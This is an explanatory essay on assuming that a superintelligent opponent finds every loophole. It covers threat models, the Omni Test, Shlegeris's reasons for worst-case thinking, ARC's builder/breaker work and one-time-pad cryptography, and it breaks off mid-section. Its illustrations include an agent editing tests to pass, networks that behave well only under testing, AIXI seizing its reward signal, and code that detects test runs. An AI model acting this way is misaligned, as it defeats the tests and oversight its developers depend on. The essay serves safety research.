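# Planning for a superintelligence that has found every loophole: whether the assumption is reasonable, and how far to take it

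## What does it mean to assume an opponent that has found every loophole?

Worst-case planning is a way of judging proposals for building or supervising very capable AI systems. AI safety researchers assume that an opponent is looking for a way to defeat the proposal and, if one exists, has already found it. A single flaw is then enough to reject the proposal. They apply the method mostly to superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Critics object that no plan could pass, that no observation could count as evidence against such an opponent, and that the exercise takes effort away from likelier harms. The strength of these objections depends on which opponent the planner has in mind, which people on both sides often don't specify.

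Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) to maintain its software. The agent reads fault reports, edits the code, runs the tests and downloads components from the internet. Every change must pass the tests and get an engineer's approval before customers receive it. The agent must not access customer records.

### Loopholes in tax law and in machine learning

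A loophole is an action that the rules, safeguards or stated goal permit or fail to stop, but that defeats their purpose. An easy loophole for the agent is to edit a failing test so that it no longer checks for the fault. The change then passes, just as it would if the agent had repaired the fault.

American tax law contains a similar loophole. An investor who sells shares for less than they paid can usually set the loss against other gains. Under the wash-sale rule, the loss does not count if the investor buys the same shares, or substantially identical ones, within 30 days before or after the sale, because the investor has not really given anything up. But the rule covers "stock or securities", and federal tax law generally treats cryptocurrencies as property, as the Joint Committee on Taxation (2026), a committee of Congress, explains. So a person who bought a bitcoin for $90,000 can sell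 it for $60,000, buy another the same day and claim a $30,000 loss while still owning one bitcoin. *Digital asset wash sale benefits and pitfalls* (2025), a tax alert from the accounting firm RSM, warns that the sale must still be complete and the loss genuine.

Congress has drafted a fix. Bill text from the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) would replace "stock or securities" with "specified assets" in several provisions. The Block's *House committee releases sweeping crypto tax bill ahead of Wednesday markup* (2026) describes a larger bill that would extend the 30-day rule to traded digital assets. Legal 500's *House Digital Asset Tax Package* (2026) still lists the change as a proposal.

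The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls such moves "hacks". *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier 2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and includes tax loopholes among its examples. This definition is a little too narrow for planning because it requires that a hack be unanticipated. Lawmakers already know about the cryptocurrency gap, but it will keep working until they close it.

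Machine learning developers often choose a numerical score and train a system to raise it. A loophole is behaviour that scores well without giving the developers what they wanted. In *AI safety mindset*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a system rewarded for getting better at compressing the data from its senses will take up science and art. The idea has some appeal, because someone who discovers a law of nature can describe many observations in few symbols. Yudkowsky argues that the system could score much higher by building devices that encrypt an endless run of zeros and later reveal the key. The stream would look like noise and resist compression until the key arrived, when it would shrink to almost nothing and the score would jump without the system having done any science.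 Yudkowsky bases this example on reasoning about the goal and doesn't cite a trained system that behaved this way.

### Threat models and the worst case

To judge whether a plan survives, a planner needs a threat model, which is a description of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. In the same essay, Yudkowsky shows how easily a planner can leave something out of it. A builder locks a computer in a fortress. The program inside performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right 20-character password, and the builder proves mathematically that the program only answers "Yep" or "Nope". In the builder's threat model, the opponent can send guesses and read the answers. If the password consists of lower-case letters, there are 26^20 possibilities, about 2 × 10^28, so guessing is hopeless.

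But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so the "Nope" comes very slightly later when the first letter is right. An opponent who times the answers can work out the first letter, then the second, and so on. This takes at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network delays. The proof was correct, but its threat model didn't include an opponent who could time the answers.

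Making a worst-case assumption means judging a plan by the worst outcome its threat model allows rather than the average one. These two measures can give very different results. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which makes roughly 10^2400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 cause it to misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure should take around 10^2291 seconds to appear. The program is nearly perfect on average, but someone who understands the code may find a bad input in an afternoon. Which measure a planner should use depends largely on whether anything is choosing the inputs.

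### Where the security mindset comes from

People in computer security call this way of thinking the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a design fail as well as how to make it work. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to mail to the company, which would send some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He recommends asking, for example, whether someone could follow the letter of a law while getting around its spirit.

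The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, and added a point about oddities that do no obvious damage. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank details. A designer might have foreseen this by thinking hard about where the replies would go. Felten preferred to remove the oddity without waiting for proof of danger, because that also protects designers who are not clever enough to foresee the trouble.

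Yudkowsky takes this further in a 2017 dialogue by distinguishing ordinary paranoia from the full security mindset. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the password file, so he hides the file, encrypts it, and hides the key. Someone with the full mindset doesn't want to rely on the assumption that nobody can read the file, so she stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The computer can still check passwords, but a thief who has the file can't simply type in what he stole. She still protects the file in case the hash turns out to be weak, but her main defence relies on one fewer assumption.

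### Bounded, unlimited and omnipotent opponents

A plan holds if every action open to the opponent under that plan leads to an acceptable outcome. Yudkowsky similarly says that a bridge builder needs one design that stands up, whereas a security engineer needs a design against which all attacks fail. He limits this to attacks "that our opponents can cognitively access". Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over which attacks a plan must withstand.

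A bounded opponent has stated limits on its knowledge, time, access or resources, so A contains only the actions possible within those limits. The company might assume that its agent programs as well as a very good engineer, spends at most a day on each task, reaches only approved websites and has no one else's passwords. How well a plan does against this opponent is a matter of degree. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described this kind of approach for systems of roughly human-expert ability, with many largely independent lines of defence.

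If seven barriers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in ten million gets through them all. In the 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky considers seven hidden keys and doubts that they would fail independently, because an attacker who obtained the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other five are on the same disk. If one flaw lets an attacker past every barrier, seven barriers are worth little more than one. So a planner who relies on the number of barriers is also assuming something about how well the opponent can find a flaw they share.

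An unlimited opponent finds and uses every loophole that exists. A now contains everything the plan permits or fails to stop, including the flaw in the website filter that no human has noticed and the wording that gets a tired engineer to approve a bad change. This opponent still loses if no action available to the agent leads to the customer records, directly or through a person, because no amount of intelligence can produce such an action. Yudkowsky's dialogue says a contest with a flawless system is "not an arm-wrestling contest". The standard is severe but coarse. A plan with a thousand obvious holes and a plan with one very obscure hole both fail, so the standard doesn't help a planner who has only flawed plans to choose from.

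An omnipotent opponent can bring about any outcome, whether or not the plan has a loophole. If it wants the customer records published, it will publish them, whether the rules are careful or there are none. Every plan has the same result against this opponent, so testing plans against it can't show which is better, and losing to it is no evidence that a plan is bad.

The definition of superintelligence does not settle which of these to assume. A system could be far better than any human at finding loopholes and still miss some or run out of time, and it would need a loophole to exist. Critics who say that nobody can plan against a god are right about the omnipotent opponent, but they have not addressed the unlimited one. Advocates also make a mistake when they find one hole in a proposal and conclude that a superintelligence would exploit it. They need a separate argument that a system much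 better than us would miss nothing.

### The Omni Test

One well-known safety proposal, however, does have omnipotence in its name. Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a 2016 entry on the explanatory website Arbital, calls it the Omni Test. The designer imagines that the AI system, as it stands, suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the running code would then lead to catastrophe, only ignorance or weakness was holding the system back, and the designer should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the sudden power may be. The system passes if it goes on acting as its designers intended, or if it fails safely, for instance by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself.

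Yudkowsky compares this with rocket software. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make the engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, its engineers would conclude that the program mishandles some general class of cases and that they had happened to notice one of them. Imagining an omnipotent AI is likewise meant to reveal general flaws in a design, whether or not anyone expects to face such an AI.

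AIXI is an example of a design that fails the test. It is a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and no real computer could run it in full. It chooses whatever actions bring the most reward through a signal, which Hutter pictured its creators controlling and using to train it. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself. The same design would please its creators while it is weak and take the signal from them once it is strong enough.

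A harder case is a system that gains abilities quickly while programmers watch, ready to press a pause button. This works only if the programmers can react faster than the system gains abilities. Yudkowsky would have the system detect its own new abilities and wait for a programmer's approval before using them. He also prefers lists of permitted actions to lists of forbidden ones, because any option the system newly discovers is then off limits by default. If the company's agent comes across a working password for the customer database, it should stop and report the password, even though nobody thought to forbid using it.

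All this applies to the first of the test's two layers, a system that does not search for ways to do harm. When designing this layer, the designer pretends that every external safeguard will fail. For the second layer, the designer supposes that the first has failed and adds fallback measures to prevent total catastrophe, such as a metal cage around the hardware that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky intends these measures only for an AI with "realistic amounts of power", one that cannot break the laws of physics.

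Neither layer requires anyone to defeat an omnipotent opponent. The Omni Test assumes the same power for every design and compares what each would do with it. This lets it rank designs, whereas assuming an omnipotent opponent gives no way to rank plans, because they would all fail. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky calls security that stops superintelligences from getting what they want "unobtainable" and advises avoiding such an opponent altogether. The Omni Test is meant to keep designers from building one.

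It is less clear whether developers can comply. A system that searches widely for ways to finish a job will, if it is capable enough, also find ways to avoid being switched off first, and no one has a general method for preventing this while keeping the wide search. Yudkowsky asks why a designer would write a program like that, but the question suits hand-written code better than a trained neural network. Developers of a neural network choose the data and the training method, and only find out afterwards, imperfectly, what dispositions they have produced.

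### A forecast, a design requirement or a search for premises

An engineer at the company who proposes to assume that the agent finds every loophole may be predicting that this agent, or a successor, really will. If so, she owes her colleagues evidence about what such systems can do and how soon. A forecast can be alarming even if the AI doesn't find every loophole. In *New Book*, Schneier expects trouble from an AI that finds dozens or hundreds of loopholes in financial regulations, because the institutions that repair loopholes work at the pace at which people find them.

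She may instead be stating a design requirement, that the agent's safety must not depend on its being weak. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant puts this more generally. He calls a system robust to scaling up if it does not depend on its power staying limited, and suggests imagining that it has fully maximised whatever it optimises. The probability of that happening would not settle whether the requirement is a good one. Its defenders have to show that designers can meet it, or come close enough to benefit, without giving up too much. Garrabrant is unsure of this. He calls such robustness very difficult and says people may have to rely on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far.

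Or she may only want to find hidden premises. The company believes its customer records are safe. When its engineers imagine an agent that misses nothing, they notice they have been assuming that nobody left a database password in an old configuration file, and they can check. This use needs very little defence. The exercise only has to turn up premises worth checking without taking too long, and the engineers can then use ordinary evidence to judge how much each premise matters. Garrabrant asks for at least this much awareness, saying that people who build a system that is not robust to scale should realise they are doing so.

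It is a mistake to defend one of these meanings and then draw conclusions from another. Finding the forgotten password is no evidence that the agent would ever have looked for it, and a hundred months without an incident would not be a good reason to leave it in the file.

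## When is it right to assume the worst?

An engineer who assumes that her agent will find every loophole will probably be told that this is far-fetched, and how she should answer depends on why she assumes it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) gives six reasons an AI safety researcher might assume the worst: something may be searching for harmful actions; most of the available options may be bad; she may want a solution that works in every case; she may want to work where effort makes the most difference; she may be clearing away many small risks; or she may be correcting for optimism. Shlegeris thinks people in the field often confuse these reasons, and says he confused two of them himself until shortly before he wrote the list.

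### An opponent that searches

Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the actions proposed by an AI whose aims differ from theirs. He expects the AI to find something harmful that they miss.

Suppose the company's agent has a million possible actions, and 10 of them would expose the customer records. An agent that picks one action at random does harm with probability 1 in 100,000. An opponent can instead draw many actions, check each one and use any harmful action it finds. If *k* of *N* actions are harmful and the opponent makes *n* random draws, it finds at least one with probability

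1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*kn*/*N*).

With a million draws, it almost certainly succeeds. The engineers then find and remove nine of the ten harmful actions.

| Draws | 10 harmful actions | 1 harmful action | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The repair is well worth making against the opponent with 100,000 draws. But the result depends only on the product of *k* and *n*, so removing nine-tenths of the harmful actions has the same effect as removing nine-tenths of the opponent's draws. If next year's agent can make ten times as many draws, the company is back at 63%. An unlimited opponent will succeed until the tenth repair removes the last harmful action.

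This calculation treats all ten harmful actions as equally easy to find. Engineers will usually remove the ones they find most easily, so the last one left is probably harder than average for a person to find, though it may not be hard for an agent that searches differently. Real searchers don't search at random, and they also have limits, which matter a great deal when deciding how far down the table to look.

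If the engineer has this reason for her assumption, she can agree that the action would be strange and reply that something is selecting for strange actions of that sort. As Shlegeris puts it, her colleague then has to argue that nothing is selecting for harm, that no harmful action exists, or that the harmful actions are too hard for this opponent to find. Only the first two arguments can work against an unlimited opponent.

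A system doesn't have to be hostile to search for loopholes. The security expert in MIRI's 2017 dialogue says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." An agent rewarded when tests pass searches for ways to make them pass, and deleting a test is one way to do that.

### Bad options chosen by chance

Things can also go badly when nothing is searching for a harmful option, simply because most of the options are bad. Shlegeris takes his example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which discusses what kind of neural network is likely to come out of training. Developers train a network by stochastic gradient descent, making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Many different networks could do well in training, including some that behave well only while that serves other aims. The paper argues that there are more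 paths to such a deceptive network than to a reliably well-behaved one.

Gradient descent isn't aimed at finding a deceptive network, however. If half the networks it might produce are fine, Shlegeris says, the developers have an even chance of getting a fine one. The risk depends on how common the bad networks are. If 10 in a million are bad and training picks more or less at random, removing nine of those 10 cuts the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. A partial repair reduces the risk proportionally because a bad network can't search for loopholes unless training produces it.

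Someone who assumes the worst for this reason thinks the bad outcome is likely. If a colleague calls it far-fetched, she should disagree, and the two of them should argue about how likely it is.

But training selects for a good score, and harmful networks may score well. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how this could happen. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them. A system whose main goal was to be widely deployed would therefore look well behaved in every test. If training happened to nudge a capable system towards such a goal, the good results would reinforce the change, and further training might make the system smarter without correcting the goal. Gradient descent would then favour a harmful network even though nothing in the process was designed to find one. So it isn't enough that training doesn't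 aim at harm. Developers also need to know whether a harmful system would show the behaviour they reward.

### Solutions that work in every case

Cryptographers routinely assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also keeps them private when nobody is listening. More generally, if a plan's worst outcome is acceptable, so is its average outcome, but a plan can have an acceptable average outcome and still have an unacceptable worst one.

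AI safety researchers sometimes work the same way. Shlegeris mentions a line of work on training methods in which researchers assume they have no tools for seeing what goes on inside a network. They expect to have some, but they make this assumption because they are trying to develop an alternative to relying on those tools.

A researcher with this aim can agree that her scenario is surprisingly bad and still want to solve it, since the solution should then work whatever the facts turn out to be. Shlegeris adds the condition that nobody has yet convinced her that her pessimism makes the problem impossible. It is easy to make a problem impossible by accident. If the future may bear no relation to the past, no learning method can predict well. If the company assumes that its tests are worthless, that its engineer approves everything and that its database has no lock, it has nothing left to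 build a safeguard from. It will usually learn more by being very pessimistic about one of these and realistic about the others.

### Working where effort changes most

A researcher may also study a bad scenario because her work would make the most difference there. Suppose the chance of success *p* depends on *x*, the safety work people have done minus the work the problem requires. A convenient model is the logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so a small piece of work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds as at either extreme.

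Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) shows what this means for a hopeless project. A company is building drones that will fly around buying and selling goods, and its head, Mr Topaz, sees no need to think about security yet. A security expert puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against the drones being secure. She supposes that tactful advice could improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against. The chance of success would rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, which is still almost zero. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance from 15% to about 47%, making the advice well worth giving.

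Shlegeris points out that what this argument recommends depends on how optimistic the researcher is. If she thinks failure is unlikely, she should look at worlds worse than she expects, but if she thinks it is almost certain, she should look at better ones. Even an optimist should stop at worlds where success and failure are roughly equally likely. The argument gives her no reason to plan for an opponent so strong that nothing she does is likely to help.

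She also has to consider how likely the hard world is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the problem is hard enough to make the chance of failure 50%, and that otherwise the chance of failure is 1%. Multiplying each world's probability by its slope gives 0.0125 for the hard world and 0.0094 for the easy one, so the hard world comes out slightly ahead. If its probability were below about 4%, the easy world would come out ahead. She should also consider how many people already work on each problem, because a neglected problem with a low slope may still have easy work left to do.

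The same argument can lead pessimists to assume whatever would let them succeed. In the drone dialogue, one character can't see how to win if the security expert is right, so she proposes assuming that the expert is wrong. The expert replies that a person might do this once in a lifetime, but that doing it more than once is "sheer madness". A planner who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%.

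Christiano's current work is an example of the effort argument. In *Returning to ARC* he guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC is developing a backup for that case. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He can agree with someone who calls the scenario unlikely and still work on it, because he thinks few other projects would do as much good.

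### Small risks and ordinary optimism

Some plans can fail because of any one of many unlikely events. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it. But he can imagine perhaps a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible, and thinks some people should spend time preventing them. If each of a hundred independent risks has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one happens is 9.5%. Removing half of them reduces this to 4.9%. The risks are therefore worth fixing even though each one is far-fetched. This calculation would no longer apply if an opponent were searching the hundred for one that works.

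The last reason on the list came from Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that people's plans are generally too optimistic. Shlegeris gives it a single sentence and doesn't reply to it. A natural reply would be to ask how similar forecasts turned out in the past. If a company's projects have usually taken 50% longer than planned, its managers should add 50% to the next estimate, but they have no reason to assume that the project will never finish.

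### What to believe and where to work

Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that the list comes down to when we should believe that things will go badly and when we should concentrate on the cases where they do. An opponent that searches for weaknesses, options that are mostly bad, and a record of being too optimistic all affect what we should believe. The wish for a general solution and the effort argument affect where we should work. Small risks affect both, because each is unlikely but the chance that at least one occurs may not be small.

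The answers to these two questions need separate defences, just as the engineer's forecast and her design requirement did. If a researcher spends five years on a terrible scenario because her work is most useful there, her choice is not a reason to expect that scenario.

One reviewer complained that Shlegeris's post reads "like a list of things with no clear through-line" and that it offers retorts where it should explain the deeper differences between the reasons. Another said it had cleared up a confusion they hadn't known they had. The complaint is fair, but much of what the list has in common becomes clear when you ask how much it is worth to remove nine loopholes out of ten. Removing them is worth nothing against an unlimited opponent, a tenfold reduction in risk if loopholes are hit by chance, and something in between against a bounded opponent. The reasons about where to work don't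 answer this question, so a researcher who relies on them still needs to estimate separately which of these cases she faces.

### One side proposes, the other finds the loophole

Much discussion of AI safety consists of one person proposing a safeguard and another describing how a capable AI would get around it. For example, one person suggests that a company forbid its agent to edit tests, and the other replies that the agent would write code that recognises when a test is running. If the company forbids that too, the agent would get the same result through a component it downloads. After a few exchanges everybody is tired, and they conclude either that the problem is hopeless or that the person finding loopholes would make one up for any safeguard.

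Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) turns assuming the worst into a research method. He wants a way to train AI for which nobody can tell a plausible story in which the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. The training method must also be competitive, meaning that it doesn't cost so much more than unsafe training that developers would abandon it. He alternates between proposing a training method and looking for a story in which it fails. A story counts as plausible, however improbable it is, until someone shows that it conflicts with something known about the world.

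Requiring that a method have no plausible failure story is a demanding standard, but Christiano thinks it may be easier to work with than a realistic one. It takes less time to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and he can use very simple imaginary systems, since the method is supposed to work for those too. In 2021 he guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding such a method.

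*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes several rounds of a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". In its example, an AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look perfect. To predict these false videos, the AI must have some internal record of the trick. The builder wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses this record to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

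The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answer, in the hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker describes a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. This reporter does just as well in training as an honest one, but when a trick is good enough to fool people, it says the diamond is safe.

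So the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool the other viewers, and uses the operator's answers as the correct ones, because the operator knows what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer now makes mistakes in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could devise. This reporter does well in training but gives the wrong answer when the AI uses a trick based on physics that no person understands.

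Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong and that it has the information to know better. Saying that a superintelligence would think of something isn't enough. The builder can demand more detail and look for contradictions. Christiano describes one story that failed this check, in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. The simulation would have to include the AI's own computer, which can't be done in such detail. But he found that a coarser model, still foreign to human ways of thinking, caused the same problem, so the proposal remained broken.

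When Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose strategies in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it had a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, though it said that such cases "may or may not come up in practice". ARC also acknowledges that judging strategies by such counterexamples may miss some that take advantage of how real networks are built.

If every method fails, Christiano hopes to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why the task is impossible, or of which further assumption would make it possible. He would count either as a success. Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) provides an example of such an assumption. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so well that no practical inspection of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*,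 inspecting a network scrambled like this would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the network throughout its training and record each structure as it forms. This plan adds the assumption that someone can observe the training.

The same plan treats the network and its data differently. Training has shaped the network to look good to people and possibly to fool them, so ARC doesn't want to judge it from a sample of its behaviour. ARC is content to use samples of the world's data, because nothing has shaped that data to deceive anyone. This is Shlegeris's distinction between search and chance, applied to two parts of one system.

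### Does a run of broken proposals show that no safe one exists?

Critics of the informal game say it proves much less than its players think. Each time someone finds a loophole, the designer can add a constraint, and the next loophole may be much harder to use. Suppose the company limits its agent to one hour, then cuts off its internet access, then gives it no credit for anything beyond repairing the reported fault. A clever colleague may still describe a way for the agent to reach the customer records. But if that is far harder than editing a test, the company is improving its safeguards and should continue. Calling the exercise hopeless assumes that the opponent's chance of success stays high however many constraints the designer adds.

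The critics are right as a point of logic. If twenty proposals were drawn independently at random from all the safeguards people might suggest, and every one failed, that would be good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that fewer than about 14% of such safeguards are safe. It would not show that none are, and the company needs only one safe design and a way to recognise it. Designers also learn from their failures, so the twenty-first proposal should be better than a random draw.

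The critics argue less convincingly that an AI will find the later loopholes hard because people find them hard to think of. Cutting off internet access takes actions away from the agent, but adding a sentence to its instructions may rule out only the actions its writer had in mind. Constraints can also remove the ability the company was paying for, since an agent limited to one hour won't be much help with a project that needs a month of planning. The difficulty of the last loophole doesn't matter against an unlimited opponent, so the objection works only if there are grounds for assuming that the opponent is limited.

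A run of failures is also much stronger evidence that the next attempt will fail if the failures have a common cause than if they are unrelated. In the first two rounds about the diamond, the builder's correct answers come from people, so a reporter that reproduces the best human judgement does as well in training as an honest one. Anyone who proposes a third source of human answers can expect the same difficulty before working out the details. This is why Christiano and colleagues have the breaker look first for a counterexample that defeats a whole category of strategies.

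Some prominent pessimists don't make the claim the critics attack. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he does not claim that any of the difficulties he lists is impossible for people to overcome in a hundred years. He expects disaster because people will have to succeed on the "first critical try", before they have learned which simple methods work. To answer him, the critics would need to show not only that a safe design may exist, but also that people are likely to find one in time or that they could try again after an early failure.

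The designer has to be just as careful about a run of successes. *Security Mindset*, an introduction to the idea, notes that building a secure system takes a positive argument with as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and that this is a different skill from finding holes. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety, and thinks the best he could have is a convincing argument plus some years of failed attempts to break it. How much those failures show depends on who made the attempts. Suppose one harmful action remains among the agent's million, and the company's reviewers can make 100,000 random draws. They have about a 90% chance of missing it, and an opponent with a million draws will then have a 63% chance of finding it.

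## What has come of designing against an opponent of unlimited power?

When reviewers fail to break a design, the company learns only about the attacks those reviewers could think of. A proof can also cover attacks nobody has thought of. Since the 1940s, cryptographers and complexity theorists have proved that certain designs hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This opponent can finish any calculation instantly, but the designer decides in advance what it can see and touch. That makes it weaker than the opponent described earlier, which uses every loophole that exists.

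### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) recounts the second, which was that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Only the key, a setting that the sender and receiver share, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it relied on a secret machine and lost it, it would have to design a new one.

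In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon likewise assumed that the enemy knows which system the sender is using. He called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users should expect somebody to find out eventually. He also noted that the assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because if the enemy doesn't know which of three ciphers a sender used, the designer can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key.

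The company with the software agent could likewise assume that the agent has read the code of every program that monitors it. The company would then have to rely on something the agent can't learn from that code, such as which changes the engineers will pick at random to inspect closely.

### A message that no amount of computing can recover

Shannon asked how well a cipher protects a message from an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. Most ciphers protect it poorly. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon took a text that began partway through the word "increases" and calculated what an eavesdropper could infer from each further letter. Four readings were still fairly likely after three letters, but only the correct one was left after five. Adding keys only delays this. A cipher that replaces each letter of the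 alphabet with another, chosen at random, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10^26, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of English would leave a single solution.

A one-time pad uses a new random shift for each letter. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and suppose the message is HOLD and the key is QCWK. Adding H (7) and Q (16) gives 23, which is X. Doing the same for the other letters, and starting again at A after Z, gives XQHN.

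An eavesdropper who tries all 26^4 = 456,976 keys will find HOLD under the key QCWK, SELL under the key FMWC, and every other four-letter string under exactly one key. All the keys were equally likely, so she learns nothing from the search about which message the sender wrote.

Shannon called this perfect secrecy. If *M* is the message and *E* is what the eavesdropper intercepts, Bayes' theorem gives

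P(*M* | *E*) = P(*M*) × P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E*).

The eavesdropper learns nothing if P(*M* | *E*) always equals P(*M*). This is true exactly when every message is equally likely to produce any given *E*. With the four-letter pad, every message has a 1 in 456,976 chance of producing any given *E*.

The proof requires a random key that is as long as the message and that the sender uses only once. Shannon's smallest example shows why the key must be random. It has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the opposite. An eavesdropper already thinks "yes" is 90% likely and then intercepts a 0. If the sender chose between the keys with a fair coin, the chance of "yes" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), which is still 90%. If the sender picks key A 80% of the time, the chance rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 97%.

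The key must be as long as the message because perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Whatever the eavesdropper intercepts, every message must remain possible, and each needs a different key to turn it into the intercepted text. With only 1,000 keys for the four-letter messages, she could rule out all but 1,000 of them.

If the sender uses a key twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels out the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. When the messages are long, few pairs of sensible texts have that difference.

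*VENONA*, an overview in the US National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac, reports that the company that made the KGB's one-time pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages during the German advance on Moscow in the Second World War. The duplicates went to users far apart to try to limit the damage. American analysts had thought the system unbreakable and made no serious effort against it until 1943. They eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages, which helped to identify over 200 people connected with Soviet military intelligence or the KGB. They could do this without supercomputers because the duplicates violated the proof's condition that each page be used only once.

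Even a correctly used pad protects only against eavesdropping. Shannon assumed that the key reached the receiver by a route the enemy couldn't intercept, perhaps a messenger. An opponent who can alter the message could change the 0 to a 1 and reverse the answer without knowing what it was.

### Encryption that relies on the opponent's limits

A pad for a one-gigabyte file needs a one-gigabyte key, which the sender must deliver in secret. Most modern encryption avoids this by using short keys and assuming an opponent with limited computing power. *Cryptography*, a textbook, calls a system computationally secure if even the best possible method of breaking it takes an infeasible number of operations. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for any real attacker to try. An opponent with unlimited computing power could try them all, and by Shannon's argument a key that short can't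 perfectly conceal a long file.

It is also hard to know what the best possible method is. The widely used RSA system is secure only if nobody can efficiently split very large numbers into their prime factors. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) points out that a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would make that assumption false. People accept RSA's weaker guarantee because it is much easier to use than a one-time pad. Unlike people who use a one-time pad properly, they have to revise their estimate of the opponent as computers and algorithms improve.

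### How a weak checker can test an all-powerful prover

The one-time pad keeps information away from a powerful opponent, while an interactive proof lets a weak checker get reliable information from one. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince the checker that a statement is true. The checker can do only short calculations and has no reason to trust the prover.

Suppose the statement is about two graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, which the checker can test line by line. Showing that two large graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because the prover would have to rule out every relabelling, and there are about 3 × 10^64 of them for graphs with 50 dots.

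In *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how a prover can convince a checker that two graphs differ in more than their labels. Nobody then knew an efficient way to prove this in writing. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from.

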